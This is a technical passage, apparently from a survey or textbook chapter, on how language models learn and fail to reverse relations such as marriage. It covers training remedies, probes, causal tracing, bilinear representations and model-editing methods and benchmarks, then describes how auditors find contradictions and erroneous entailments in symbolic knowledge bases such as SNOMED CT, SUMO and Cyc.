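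Another option is to change the training objective. In *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, Yuan and Vlachos (2025) worked with RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. They gave the model a sentence such as "Country A borders country B" and the same sentence with the names swapped, and it had to classify the second as following from the first or contradicting it. The data came from Wikidata and covered 14 relations, some symmetric and some one-way. The original model scored 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

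Ordinary similarity measures ignore order, so they can't represent that one sentence follows from another but not the reverse. Yuan and Vlachos replaced them with a measure based on the rotations in RotatE, and trained the model to put pairs with the same verdict close together. Accuracy rose to 100%, even when code numbers replaced the names of the entities. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100%, but it needed 336 examples, while the best version of the new method needed 48. The model's score on a general test of inference fell by 11.2% with fine-tuning and by 5.8% with the best version of the new method. When the model had to learn the similarity measure as well, that score fell by 21.5%.

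This test includes one-way relations, so a model that reversed every relation would fail it. But the model is always given the sentence, and the test uses the same 14 relations as training. RoBERTa may have learned little more than which of the 14 are symmetric, much like a list of declarations in an ontology. The result doesn't show that RoBERTa could recall Ben's spouse from a sentence about Ada.

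A third approach leaves the stored facts unchanged and trains the model to reason before it answers. Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini a few examples of such reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The training worked well for questions the model could answer by combining several facts it had learned, and it carried over to the second set of categories. Accuracy improved much less on strict reversals, which the model can't answer by combining other facts.

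When the model did succeed on strict reversals, it used trial and error. Asked for the diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through more than a dozen fictional people, recalled each one's description and checked whether it matched. Each check runs in the trained order, from name to description, so the model never has to reverse anything. The method fails if the model doesn't come up with the right name or recalls a description incorrectly. It did better than fine-tuning alone, but much worse than giving the same model all the facts in its prompt.

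| Remedy | What another marriage requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed data | One more sentence | Teaches falsehoods if applied to a one-way relation |
| Identity bridge | Two more sentences and repeats of the first | The model may copy the name in the question |
| Symmetry-aware objective | Nothing extra | Not shown to help recall, and weakens other abilities |
| Masked diffusion | Nothing extra | Requires a different kind of model and may reverse too much |
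| Reasoning before answering | A longer answer to each question | Often misses the right name |
| Facts in the prompt | Space in each prompt that may need it | Someone has to supply the right facts |

For a register of 300 couples, reversed data is the obvious choice, since it costs only 300 sentences. It becomes less attractive for text from the open web, where nobody has a list of the facts or knows which relations are symmetric. (Some researchers also hide parts of the text when training left-to-right models, which a later section covers.)

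### What to measure

A trainer who tests only symmetric facts can't distinguish a model that has learned symmetry from one that reverses everything, so the test has to include one-way relations too. If it has 100 marriages and 100 parent facts, a model that always swaps the names gets all the marriages right and all the parent facts wrong. After training on "Ada is a parent of Carl", the trainer can ask whose parent Carl is and count how often the model's answer is Ada. A model answering at random will sometimes produce Ada by chance, so the trainer has to compare that count with a baseline, such as how often the model gives the name of someone else in the family.

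Relations such as "brother", which are neither symmetric nor asymmetric, are a harder test, as are relations that the training data never states in both directions. If the model reverses a new relation, it may be swapping names whatever the relation is. A model that fails to reverse a new symmetric relation may only have memorised which of the old ones are symmetric.

The questions should cover all four combinations in the "spouse" table above, with separate scores for facts in the prompt and facts learned in training. Prompts should mention at least two couples, so that the model can't succeed by repeating the only other name. For learned facts, it also helps to compare the probabilities of the right name and other plausible names. If all the wives are equally probable, as in the one-layer model, the model has learned no usable link from husband to wife. If Ada consistently ranks above most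 of the other wives but not first, the link exists and more training might strengthen it.

Several of the experiments also produced side effects that an average score would hide. Trainers should count how often the model answers with the name in the question, and report accuracy separately for short and long names. They should retest old facts as the data grows, since Zhu and colleagues' models got better at reversing facts about new people while forgetting the people they had memorised. A general test before and after training shows what else the model has lost. (Putting reverse questions to finished models, whose training data is unknown, raises further problems that belong to auditing.)

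## Finding and changing a relation inside a trained network

An inspector can find a register's symmetry axiom by searching a file. A trained network contains only its parameters and its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on while it processes a text. To learn how a network handles marriages, researchers fit small models to its activations, or change the activations and watch the output. They can also edit the parameters so that the network gives a new answer about one fact.

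### What a probe shows

A probe is a small model fitted to a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model encodes whether a person is married. She runs the model on the names of 1,000 people and records the activations at the last token of each name in one layer. Using 800 of the people, she fits a weighted sum of the activations that is high for married people and low for the rest. She then tests it on the other 200.

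If the probe does well on the 200, the activations contain information about marriage in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still not use that information when it answers questions. A probe with many adjustable numbers can also learn the task by itself. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, mention limiting the probe's training and comparing it with a control task as precautions against this. The researcher could, for example, label people "married" at random. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the network. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that this probe can't read.

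Finding a rule is harder than finding facts. A probe that decodes "Ben" from Ada's activations and "Ada" from Ben's would also succeed if the network had memorised the two answers separately. Evidence of a shared rule requires fitting the probe on some couples and testing it on others, and preferably an intervention as well.

### Changing activations

Causal tracing is an intervention that Meng and colleagues used in the 2022 experiment with the Eiffel Tower. Applied to a marriage, it starts with a normal run on "Ada is married to", in which the researcher records every activation. She then adds noise to Ada's name, so that the model loses the answer, and in further runs puts the recorded activations back one at a time. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, express the result as a share of the lost probability:

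effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If "Ben" has a probability of 0.8 in the normal run, 0.1 with the noise and 0.45 after one activation is restored, the effect is 0.5.

Guo and colleagues traced facts in LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, by hiding the subject instead of adding noise to it. Restoring the first nine layers together at the subject's position gave an effect of 0.936. Among single components, only the first attention layer had a sizeable effect (about 0.23) and no multilayer perceptron exceeded about 0.03, so testing layers one at a time would have missed most of the mechanism.

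Tracing shows which activations matter for an answer but, as Hase and colleagues' edits at other locations suggest, not necessarily where to edit.

### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez and colleagues asked what a language model computes between reading a subject and naming the object. In "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activations at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final activations, from which the model reads off "trumpet". Many non-linear layers lie between them. The researchers replaced all of these with one formula per relation:

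o ≈ βWs + b

W is a table of slopes, called the Jacobian, that shows how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The researchers averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation. The slopes alone underestimated the changes in o, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant β. They derived the formula from the network's own computation instead of training it, so the formula is unlikely to have learned the task by itself.

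They tested it in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the formula's top answer matches the model's. Causality runs the formula backwards. To make the model say "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final activations o′ of a guitarist, computed

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

and added Δs to s. (In practice they used an approximate inverse.) If the model then says "guitar", the formula has captured something that the model uses.

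For 48% of the 47 relations tested on GPT-J, a linear formula worked for a majority of subjects. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. For almost all relations, interventions worked more often than the faithfulness scores suggested. Both the faithfulness and intervention tests checked only the first token of the answer.

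Family relations are among the difficult ones. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model. The formula matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They could partly predict these scores without using the relation, from the model's likely continuations of "[name] is known for". Across 28 relations, these predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the right country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father only 11% of the time. A linear formula seems to work best when the answer is already prominent among the model's associations with the subject.

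Even a perfect formula for "spouse" would not show that the model represents the relation as symmetric. It would show that the model reads out everyone's spouse in the same way, but the model might still store "Ben" as an attribute of Ada and "Ada" as an unrelated attribute of Ben. We also can't apply the formula twice to check whether it leads from Ada to Ben and back, because its input comes from a middle layer and its output belongs to the last layer.

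### A thousand invented families

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for a structure that does connect the two directions. They trained small language models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten. In each family, two couples had a son and a daughter each, and a child of one couple married a child of the other and also had a son and a daughter. The text used eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister) in bare sentences such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", meaning that Emily's husband is Curtis.

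The training data included all 36 facts for half the families. For the other 500, the researchers withheld the 12 facts about fathers and mothers and used them as the test. For example, a model was trained on the fact that Curtis has a daughter, Brenda, and had to complete "Brenda father". No chain of facts in the trained direction leads from a child to its parents in these families, so the model had to use at least one fact in reverse. It also had to distinguish fathers from mothers, though the first names indicated who was male.

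Whether training succeeded depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · (step that reduces the loss)

At the peak learning rate η of 0.0003, a weight decay λ of 1 shrinks the parameters by 0.03% per step. A parameter stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps offsetting this shrinkage, which favours solutions that many facts share. Kim and colleagues tried nine weight decay values from 0 to 6, with three random starting points each. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, all of them did poorly on the withheld facts. At higher values, some still failed, but others got nearly all the withheld facts right.

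The researchers then compared models that scored below 40% on the withheld facts with models that scored above 98%. They used three probes, each of which treats a relation as a different operation on the activations s and o of the two people:

| Probe | Formula | How the researchers obtained it | Accuracy in the successful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | o′ ≈ Ws + b | Slopes from ten examples, as in Hernandez and colleagues | Near or below the baseline |
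| Translational | o ≈ s + v | v is the average of o − s | Near or below the baseline |
| Bilinear | sᵀMo ≈ 1 if the fact is true, 0 if false | M fitted to all pairs among 1,250 people | Above 95% at its peak |

Here o′ is the final-layer activation just before the model names the second person, while o comes from the same layer as s. The baseline is one third, because each family has three husbands, three sons and so on, and the shared family name narrows the answer down to these three. For the bilinear probe, the researchers chose M to minimise

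½ Σ (x − sᵀMo)² + (λ/2) Σ M²

where x is 1 or 0 for each pair, the second sum runs over the squared entries of M, and λ is now the strength of the penalty on large entries.

The bilinear probe peaked in layers 6 to 9 of 12 in the successful models and stayed low in the others. The translational probe worked well for husbands and wives in the successful models, an exception hidden by the averages. A translation can work here, as in TransE, because the two directions of the relation have different names.

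A bilinear table has 896 × 896 entries, or about 800,000 numbers per relation, while a translation has 896. The probe's flexibility alone probably does not explain the structure it found, because the researchers tested it on families it had not been fitted to, and it failed on the unsuccessful models.

They also checked whether the fitted tables obey the algebra of bilinear scores, in which transposing a table reverses its relation. The transposed table for "husband" worked as a table for "wife", and the transposed table for "sister" worked for "brother". Multiplying the tables for "mother" and "husband" gave a usable table for "father", since a mother's husband is the father in this data. These tests are stronger evidence of a rule than the probe's accuracy, because the researchers never fitted the transposes or products to the relations they tested them on.

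Kim and colleagues made 50 edits to each model. Each edit gave a woman a new husband from her own family and adjusted the output weights of the multilayer perceptron in one layer until the model learned the new sentence. They repeated this for each of the 12 layers. Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly. In the successful models, answers about the new husband's wife, the children's father, and the new husband's sons and daughters also changed. In the others, these related answers hardly changed, and the edits did more damage to unrelated facts. In a linear fit across models, the best accuracy of the bilinear probe accounted for 94% of the variance in how well edits spread (R² = 0.939).

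This correlation is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the bilinear structure makes the edits spread, because models that had learned the family rules would probably do well on both measures whatever mechanism they used. A direct test would be to disrupt the structure and check whether edits stop spreading. Kim and colleagues suggest that particular attention heads implement the structure, and leave that test to future work. Edits in layers 1 to 4 spread best. Those layers come before the ones where the probe found the structure, which is plausible if the later layers build on what the edit changed.

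The data also contained no symmetric relations. Every pair of siblings was a boy and a girl, so the inverse of "brother" was always "sister". The study is about inverse relations, and it is still an open question whether a model would learn a table for "spouse" that equals its own transpose.

### Two directions, two entries

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about models that had learned to answer reverse questions. They compared three ways of training on a fact such as "Ada > Ben", where ">" stands for some relation and "<" for its reverse. They call the first entity in the training sentence the source and the second the target.

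- Next-token prediction trains on "Ada > Ben" from left to right.
- Masked language modelling is BERT's method of filling in hidden words.
- Masked fine-tuning keeps a left-to-right model but puts an incomplete copy first, as in "___ > Ben, Ada > Ben", and computes the loss only on the complete copy.

The simplest data set had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse. Most training facts appeared in both directions, but the researchers held back the reverse of 200 facts as a test. Three other data sets used invented celebrities, comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and a made-up hierarchy of categories. The researchers trained small models from scratch on the simplest set and fine-tuned BERT and Gemma 3, an open Google model with four billion parameters, on the others.

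Next-token prediction scored near 0% on the reverse questions. Both kinds of masking did better, unless the researchers never hid the source:

| Data | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense creatures | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Seeing both names at once was therefore not enough for a model to answer "Ben <" with "Ada". It also had to be trained to produce "Ada". For masked fine-tuning on the simplest data, hiding the source was almost enough. Masked language modelling worked reliably only when training hid both the source and the target, either together or at different times. In another test, training never hid "Ben". The model used that name at every step to predict the rest of the sentence, but it scored 0% when asked to complete "Ada >".

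When given "Ben >", the models never answered "Ada", which would have wrongly reversed the relation without changing its name. They had therefore learned more than an association between Ada and Ben. The BERT model that Kassner and colleagues trained did worse, reversing every relation.

To see whether a model stores the fact once or twice, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activations at the point where it must produce the answer. They compared the angle between "Ada > ___" and "Ben < ___" with the angles between other pairs of facts, and found that the activations for the two directions lay far apart. They then subtracted one direction's activations from the other's and trained a probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. After masked language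 modelling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs that shared a source. The researchers conclude that the models behave as if they store each direction separately, but note that their tests cover only linear structure and could have missed a more complicated link.

The distances alone are weak evidence. When the network answers, one set of activations has to lead to "Ben" and the other to "Ada", so they would differ even if the network stored the marriage once and could retrieve it from either name.

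### Whether the findings conflict

Kim and colleagues' best models inferred reverse facts after ordinary next-token training, while Coda-Forno and colleagues' models scored near 0% after the same kind of training. The training texts may explain these different results. Kim and colleagues put all the sentences about a family in one document, in 1,000 random orders. Next-token training includes the first word of each sentence, so after a sentence about Brenda the model often had to predict "Curtis" as the start of the next one. This trained it to produce parents' names when the children's names were already in the text. Training on isolated facts doesn't do this. Neither study tested this explanation, and the difference in weight decay may also matter.

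The conclusions about storage also come from different measurements. Kim and colleagues compared the network's activations for two people. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared its activations for two questions, and their probe looked for a common direction that separates a fact from its reverse. A relation computed by multiplication, as in a bilinear score, need not produce such a direction. Even in Kim and colleagues' successful models, a constant offset described only the relation between husbands and wives.

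So the findings are compatible. Some networks learn a reusable operation for reversing a relation, and others probably learn each direction separately. Editing a model would be a good way to tell which it does, because if it stores two entries, changing one should leave the other unchanged. Coda-Forno and colleagues made no edits and did not use a bilinear probe. Neither study shows how large commercial models store relations, since the largest model in either had four billion parameters and all the test facts were invented.

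### Deciding what a marriage edit should change

Suppose a language model has learned that Ada's spouse is Ben and that Carl is their son. Ada has since divorced Ben and married Frank, and an engineer wants to update the model without retraining it. Before replacing (Ada, spouse, Ben) with (Ada, spouse, Frank), the engineer has to decide what else should change.

| Question after the edit | Right answer | What it tests |
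|---|---|---|
| Who is Ada's spouse? | Frank | The edit itself |
| To whom is Ada married? | Frank | Other wording |
| Who is Frank's spouse? | Ada | The reverse fact |
| Who is Ben's spouse? | Nobody | Removal of the old reverse fact |
| Where does Ada's spouse work? | Frank's employer | A fact about the new spouse |
| Who is Carl's mother married to? | Frank | A chain that leads to Ada |
| Who is Carl's father? | Ben | A related fact that should stay |
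| Where was Ada born? | As before | Another fact about Ada |
| Who is Cleo's spouse? | Dan | Another couple |

If Ada remarries, Carl's father stays the same. But if the engineer is correcting a mistake because Ada had been married to Frank all along, the model's answer about Carl's father may be wrong too. Kim and colleagues counted an edit as successful when the children's father changed along with the mother's husband. That was right for their data, in which a mother's husband was always the father, but it would be wrong for Ada.

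According to Kim and colleagues, Peter Hase and colleagues made a similar general criticism in 2024. They treated model editing as a case of belief revision, a problem with no simple solution, and argued that changing implied facts correctly is a core requirement of any edit. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to update a model's beliefs coherently. As with a register, the new fact doesn't determine which old statements to give up, and with a network the engineer also has no list of statements to choose from.

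The engineer should also ask all these questions before the edit. If the model never knew where Frank works, she can't attribute a wrong answer about his employer afterwards to the edit.

### Changing one association

Meng and colleagues' editing method is called ROME. It treats a multilayer perceptron in the middle of the network as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is a list of numbers that arises at the last token of "Ada". A table of parameters W turns it into a value, Wk, which later layers use to produce "Ben". The method first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Frank" instead. It then changes the table:

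W ← W + (v* − Wk) · k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and dividing by it makes the update affect those keys less. After the update, the key for Ada gives exactly v*.

A toy version without C shows why the method works in only one direction. Let the value be a single number, W = (3, 1), and Ada's key (1, 2). Her value is 3·1 + 1·2 = 5. To raise it to 10, the formula adds (1, 2) to W, which becomes (4, 3), and 4·1 + 3·2 = 10. If Frank's key is (2, −1), his value is 5 both before and after the edit. The question "Who is Frank's spouse?" starts from Frank's key, so the edit doesn't change the answer. For someone with a key closer to Ada's, say (1, 1), the value goes from 4 to 7, which is an unintended change.

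MEMIT, a later method by the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once. Other methods fine-tune a few parameters, train a second network to compute the changes, or leave the parameters unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt.

### Testing the reverse fact

*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BAKE to test whether edits work in reverse. For example, after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, the model should answer "What is the capital of England?" with Paris instead of London. The benchmark includes only edits for which the model already knew the original reverse answer, so a failure doesn't mean that the model can't understand the question. It uses open questions only when the reverse has a single answer. If there are several, as with the books Kafka wrote, the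 model is asked to judge a particular statement.

The revised version of the paper includes AlphaEdit, a 2025 method. On a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, AlphaEdit got 98.45% of the edited facts right in the forward direction and 0.88% in reverse. Most methods did not make the correct reverse answer more probable. Putting the new fact in the prompt raised the reverse score to 51.78%, though the model sometimes gave irrelevant answers.

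BAKE is harder than Ada's case in one respect, because England already has a capital and the new answer has to replace a familiar one. If Frank was single, "Ada" has no earlier answer to replace, but the model still has to produce her name from his, which the edit did not train it to do.

### Testing implied and unrelated facts

In 2024, Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the wider consequences of an edit, which they called ripple effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists its six criteria as logical generalisation, two kinds of compositionality, subject aliasing, preservation and relation specificity. For Ada's marriage, logical generalisation covers the reverse fact. Compositionality covers Frank's employer and the spouse of Carl's mother, and subject aliasing covers questions about Ada under another name. Relation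 specificity concerns her birthplace. Preservation matters for relations with several answers, since adding a second child shouldn't erase the first.

Editing methods have generally done badly on such tests. On two diffusion models, the 2026 paper reports logical generalisation accuracies of 33% and 50%, based on only nine and eight successfully edited facts. The paper also warns against comparing methods' scores on the other criteria, because they cover only successful edits, and different methods succeeded on different edits. An engineer should therefore report how many edits failed outright alongside these scores.

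Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, give a theoretical reason for these failures. The training signal for an edit specifies only what should follow "Ada's spouse is". Countless parameter settings satisfy it equally well but can produce different answers to other prompts. Which one the method reaches depends on its design, the original model and even incidental settings. MEMIT, for example, can satisfy the edit by making the model answer "Frank" whenever Ada comes up, even when the question is where she was born. After MEMIT edits, three models favoured the new answer in 70% to 75% of questions about a different relation of the same subject, compared with 18% to 21% of questions about the same relation with another subject. Lowering one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the problem more than a published method designed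 to fix it.

But edited models did much better when the researchers used them as ordinary chatbots. In earlier tests, a model had to complete a sentence such as "The employer of Ada's spouse is" immediately. In a chat, it can first write that Ada's spouse is Frank and then recall where Frank works. With ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for consistency with the new facts on questions of this kind, compared with 6.4 before editing. Another language model scored the answers, and human raters largely agreed with its scores. Most answers were fully right (57%) or completely wrong (24%), and the model had reasoned step by step in 81% of the correct ones.

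This result helps with Frank's employer but probably not with his spouse, because Chaudhry and colleagues found with Gemini that reasoning before answering helps much less with strict reversals.

Tests should also look for general damage. In a 2025 study of transformers trained on synthetic data, Kento Nishi and colleagues found that an edit can break up the geometric arrangement in which a network stores related facts. According to Kim and colleagues, this damage occurred alongside failures in reasoning. A model whose structure lets edits spread to the reverse fact may therefore lose that ability if an edit is too aggressive.

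Edits can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which is usually measured by a rise in perplexity. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) report that single ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in a Llama 3.2 model.

### The old answer is still there

A successful edit doesn't necessarily remove the old fact. Holmov and colleagues looked for a set of parameters that many edits share. They trained one mask, a list of positions in the edited table to set to zero, to return models with different edits to their original answers. The mask zeroed 4.5% to 15.3% of the table, depending on the model and method. For 68% to 82% of the edits it had not been trained on, the mask made the original answer once again more probable than the new one.

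The mask contains no facts, and it worked on facts it was not trained on, so it can't have taught the models the old answers. These must have survived the edit. The researchers found that edits produce an unusually strong signal that later layers attend to too much, which drowns out the original fact. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

So in Ada's case, "Ben" may still be recoverable after every direct question returns "Frank". Holmov and colleagues also think suppression explains why edits don't spread to related facts. That is plausible, since the edit hasn't changed whatever the model uses to answer questions about Ben, but their experiments reversed edits and did not test how edits spread.

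### Writing both directions

The practical remedy is to edit the reverse fact as well, and in diffusion models one sentence can supply both edits. Guo and colleagues found that the first attention layer in these models adds information about the relation's wording at the position of whichever entity is visible. The key for a marriage therefore depends on the person, the phrase and the direction of the question. Their method hides "Frank" in "Ada is married to Frank" and fits a value that restores it, then hides "Ada" and does the same. It also hides parts of the phrase so that the edit covers other wordings. On BAKE, correct reverse answers rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, another diffusion model. Published editing methods for left-to-right models gained less than three percentage points.

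The method hides names without swapping them, so it doesn't make a one-way relation false by reversing it. For example, it turns "Ada is a parent of Carl" into "___ is a parent of Carl", which is still true when Ada fills the blank. But it installs a separate value for each direction, which adds a second association without teaching the model that marriage is symmetric. Each new marriage therefore needs its own two values.

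With a left-to-right model, the engineer has to write the second edit, (Frank, spouse, Ada), herself. The model may still give Ada as Ben's spouse. Deleting one entry in the register would remove both directions of the old marriage, but a ROME-type edit can't delete anything because it requires a new target answer. She therefore has to add a third edit that makes the model output that Ben is divorced.

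## Auditing a symbolic knowledge base

The auditor of a symbolic knowledge base has a list of the statements that an edit might affect, which someone editing a fact about a marriage in a neural network lacks. She can go through the axioms, test whether the whole base is consistent, identify conclusions that shouldn't follow, and find the statements responsible for each. She can then look for misplaced and missing facts, trace entries to their sources, and check a sample of entries against the world. A reasoner does much of the early work, but the last two steps require a person to look outside the knowledge base.

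### Listing the axioms

The axioms of SNOMED CT, a terminology that hospitals use to code diagnoses and procedures, are easy to list because its publisher releases them as OWL expressions (SNOMED International, *SNOMED CT OWL Reference Set Specification*). In other systems, some rules are in the program. A list of axioms would omit the register's two-column search routine and Cyc's special-purpose reasoners, so the auditor needs the code as well.

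Researchers usually translate Cyc and SUMO into first-order logic to test them, because theorem provers accept that format. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, warn that a consistent translation may still misrepresent the original.

An auditor can also use the list to find missing statements. Tammet (2020), in *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning*, examined several large knowledge bases, including OpenCyc, the public part of Cyc, and found that basic information about human relatives seemed to be mostly missing. Several of the bases also lacked statements such as "a cat is not a dog", which a reasoner needs to detect that an animal has been wrongly entered as both.

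### A marriage to a ship

Suppose the register contains these five statements among its entries:

1. (x, spouse, y) ⇒ (y, spouse, x)
2. (x, spouse, y) ⇒ x is a person
3. x is a person ⇒ x is not a ship
4. (Ada, spouse, Olympias)
5. Olympias is a ship

Statements 1 and 4 imply (Olympias, spouse, Ada). Olympias is therefore a person by statement 2, and so not a ship by statement 3, which contradicts statement 5.

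The contradiction needs all five statements. To prove this, it is enough to describe, for each statement, a situation in which the other four are true:

| Statement given up | How the other four can be true | When this is the right repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Spouse" is symmetric | The relation runs only from Ada to Olympias | "Spouse" records whom a person names as their spouse |
| 2. Its first argument is a person | The relation runs both ways, and Olympias is only a ship | The register includes ceremonial marriages to objects |
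| 3. No person is a ship | Olympias is both | "Person" means "legal person", and the law treats some ships as such |
| 4. Ada's spouse is Olympias | Olympias is a ship, and nobody is married | The clerk entered Ada's ship in the wrong field |
| 5. Olympias is a ship | Olympias is a woman married to Ada | Somebody confused a woman with a ship of the same name |

The five statements together produce this contradiction, and removing any one of them resolves it. Such a set is called a justification. The derivation gives no reason to prefer one repair to another. An auditor who knows that Olympias is the name of both Alexander the Great's mother and a modern replica of a Greek warship will suspect that the register uses one name for two things, but that suspicion comes from her knowledge of history.

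Classical logic makes the register useless until somebody repairs it, because a contradiction entails every statement. "Olympias is a ship" entails that Olympias is a ship or Cleo is a Roman emperor. The register also entails that Olympias is not a ship, so Cleo must be a Roman emperor. Tammet proposes keeping the classical prover but discarding any proof that reaches a contradiction without using the question. This prevents the conclusion about Cleo, but the prover can still find support for both answers to whether Olympias is a ship.

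### Searching for contradictions in SUMO and Cyc

The direct way to prove that a knowledge base is consistent is to construct a situation in which all its statements are true. This rarely works for large bases, because most are true only in very large or infinite situations. Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues searched for contradictory subsets of the axioms instead, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*. Their program picks a symbol, such as the name of a relation, and collects axioms that contain it. It then adds axioms that define the other symbols in those axioms, and gives a theorem prover three seconds to find a contradiction.

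They first applied this method to a version of SUMO with 55,588 formulas. Of 48,600 subsets, 653 were contradictory and 6,566 were consistent. The prover ran out of time on the other 41,381, or 85%. The proofs of contradiction used 67 different sets of axioms, all of which included the same faulty definition of the union of two classes, which used "instance" where it should have used "member". After they removed this definition, they found no more contradictions, though with so many timeouts others could remain.

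An axiom may be correct even if it occurs in every contradiction, though that is a good reason to check it. In the register, any contradiction derived by reversing a marriage will involve the symmetry axiom, even if the error is in the clerk's entries. In SUMO, the researchers could confirm the mistake by reading the definition.

The same method found two contradictions in a fragment of OpenCyc. The first involved seven axioms, including two that mixed up types of temporal things with types of geographical regions, which Schulz and colleagues call a clear mistake in Cyc itself. The second involved 20 axioms, and they could not identify its cause with certainty.

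These two contradictions don't show what share of Cyc's statements are true. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, explains that outsiders could not readily measure this because Cyc had no specific task on which to test it and its internals were hard to inspect without help from the Cyc team. He presumed that nearly all its statements were true because people had written them by hand, but he cited no measurement. He also suspected that statements might use the same symbol in slightly different senses, so that each was true in its own sense but no single sense made them all true.

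### Conclusions that should not follow

A knowledge base can entail absurd conclusions without contradicting itself. Schlobach points out in *Debugging and Semantic Clarification by Pinpointing* that debugging by contradiction works only if the base contains some form of negation. The logic behind SNOMED CT in 2005 had no negation, so no consistency test could have caught the error when its axioms entailed that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand. A hospital that used these entailments to find patients with hand amputations would have included people who had lost only a finger.

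Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, traced the error to a workaround for transitivity. A finger is part of the hand and the hand is part of the upper limb, so the finger is part of the upper limb. SNOMED CT's logic had no way to declare "part of" transitive, so its editors gave each body part three concepts. For the hand, these were the entire hand, its proper parts, and "hand structure", which covered both. In a simplified version, the error takes four statements:

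- An amputation of the finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
- An amputation of the hand is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.
- Every finger structure is a proper part of the hand.
- Every proper part of the hand is a hand structure.

With "injury" in place of "amputation", the same reasoning leads to the correct conclusion that an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand. The two derivations have the same form and share the last two statements, so only somebody who knows what an amputation is can tell which conclusion is wrong. Deleting either of the shared statements would remove the correct conclusion too. A better repair is to define amputations by the entire finger or the entire hand and leave the definitions of injuries unchanged.

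Auditors can generate some tests automatically. *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies* (2017) describes such tests for an ontology based on SUMO. In one case, a prover's proof pointed to two axioms, one stating that nobody is their own sibling and an incorrect one that also involved "sibling". The researchers replaced the incorrect axiom. An auditor of the register could also list conclusions that must never follow, such as (Ada, sibling, Ada), and test for them whenever an axiom changes.

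### Finding the statements responsible

Once the auditor has an unwanted conclusion, she can find a justification by elimination. She removes each statement from the base in turn, uses the reasoner to check whether the conclusion still follows, and puts the statement back only if it doesn't. After one pass through the base, the remaining statements are a justification. With the five statements about Olympias and 300 unrelated marriages, this takes 305 tests and leaves only the five.

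The procedure did not finish within 24 hours on the 2005 release of SNOMED CT, which had 379,704 axioms. A faster version splits the base in half and tests whether one half is enough to produce the error. If it is, the procedure discards the other half. Otherwise, it searches each half for the axioms needed in combination with the other. The faster version found six axioms that produce the amputation error in about 26 minutes.

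Baader and Suntisrivaraporn reduced the time much further by first collecting the axioms that could matter. Starting from "amputation of finger", their program adds every axiom whose left-hand side uses only terms it has already collected, then collects the terms on the right-hand side, and repeats. For the amputation error, this took 0.04 seconds and left 57 axioms. Extracting the six from these took half a second.

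A conclusion can have more than one justification. For example, if the clerk entered a marriage under both spouses, either entry is enough to conclude that they are married. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn showed that the six axioms were the only justification of the amputation error. They also examined 27,477 of SNOMED CT's more than five million conclusions about which concepts fall under which, and found that 68% had a single justification. The justifications they extracted contained seven axioms on average and 36 at most, few enough for a person to read.

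In general, however, the number of justifications can grow exponentially. If a derivation has ten stages, with two independent routes through each, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, justifications. *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* nevertheless reports computing every justification for every such conclusion in SNOMED CT, and describes this as a first.

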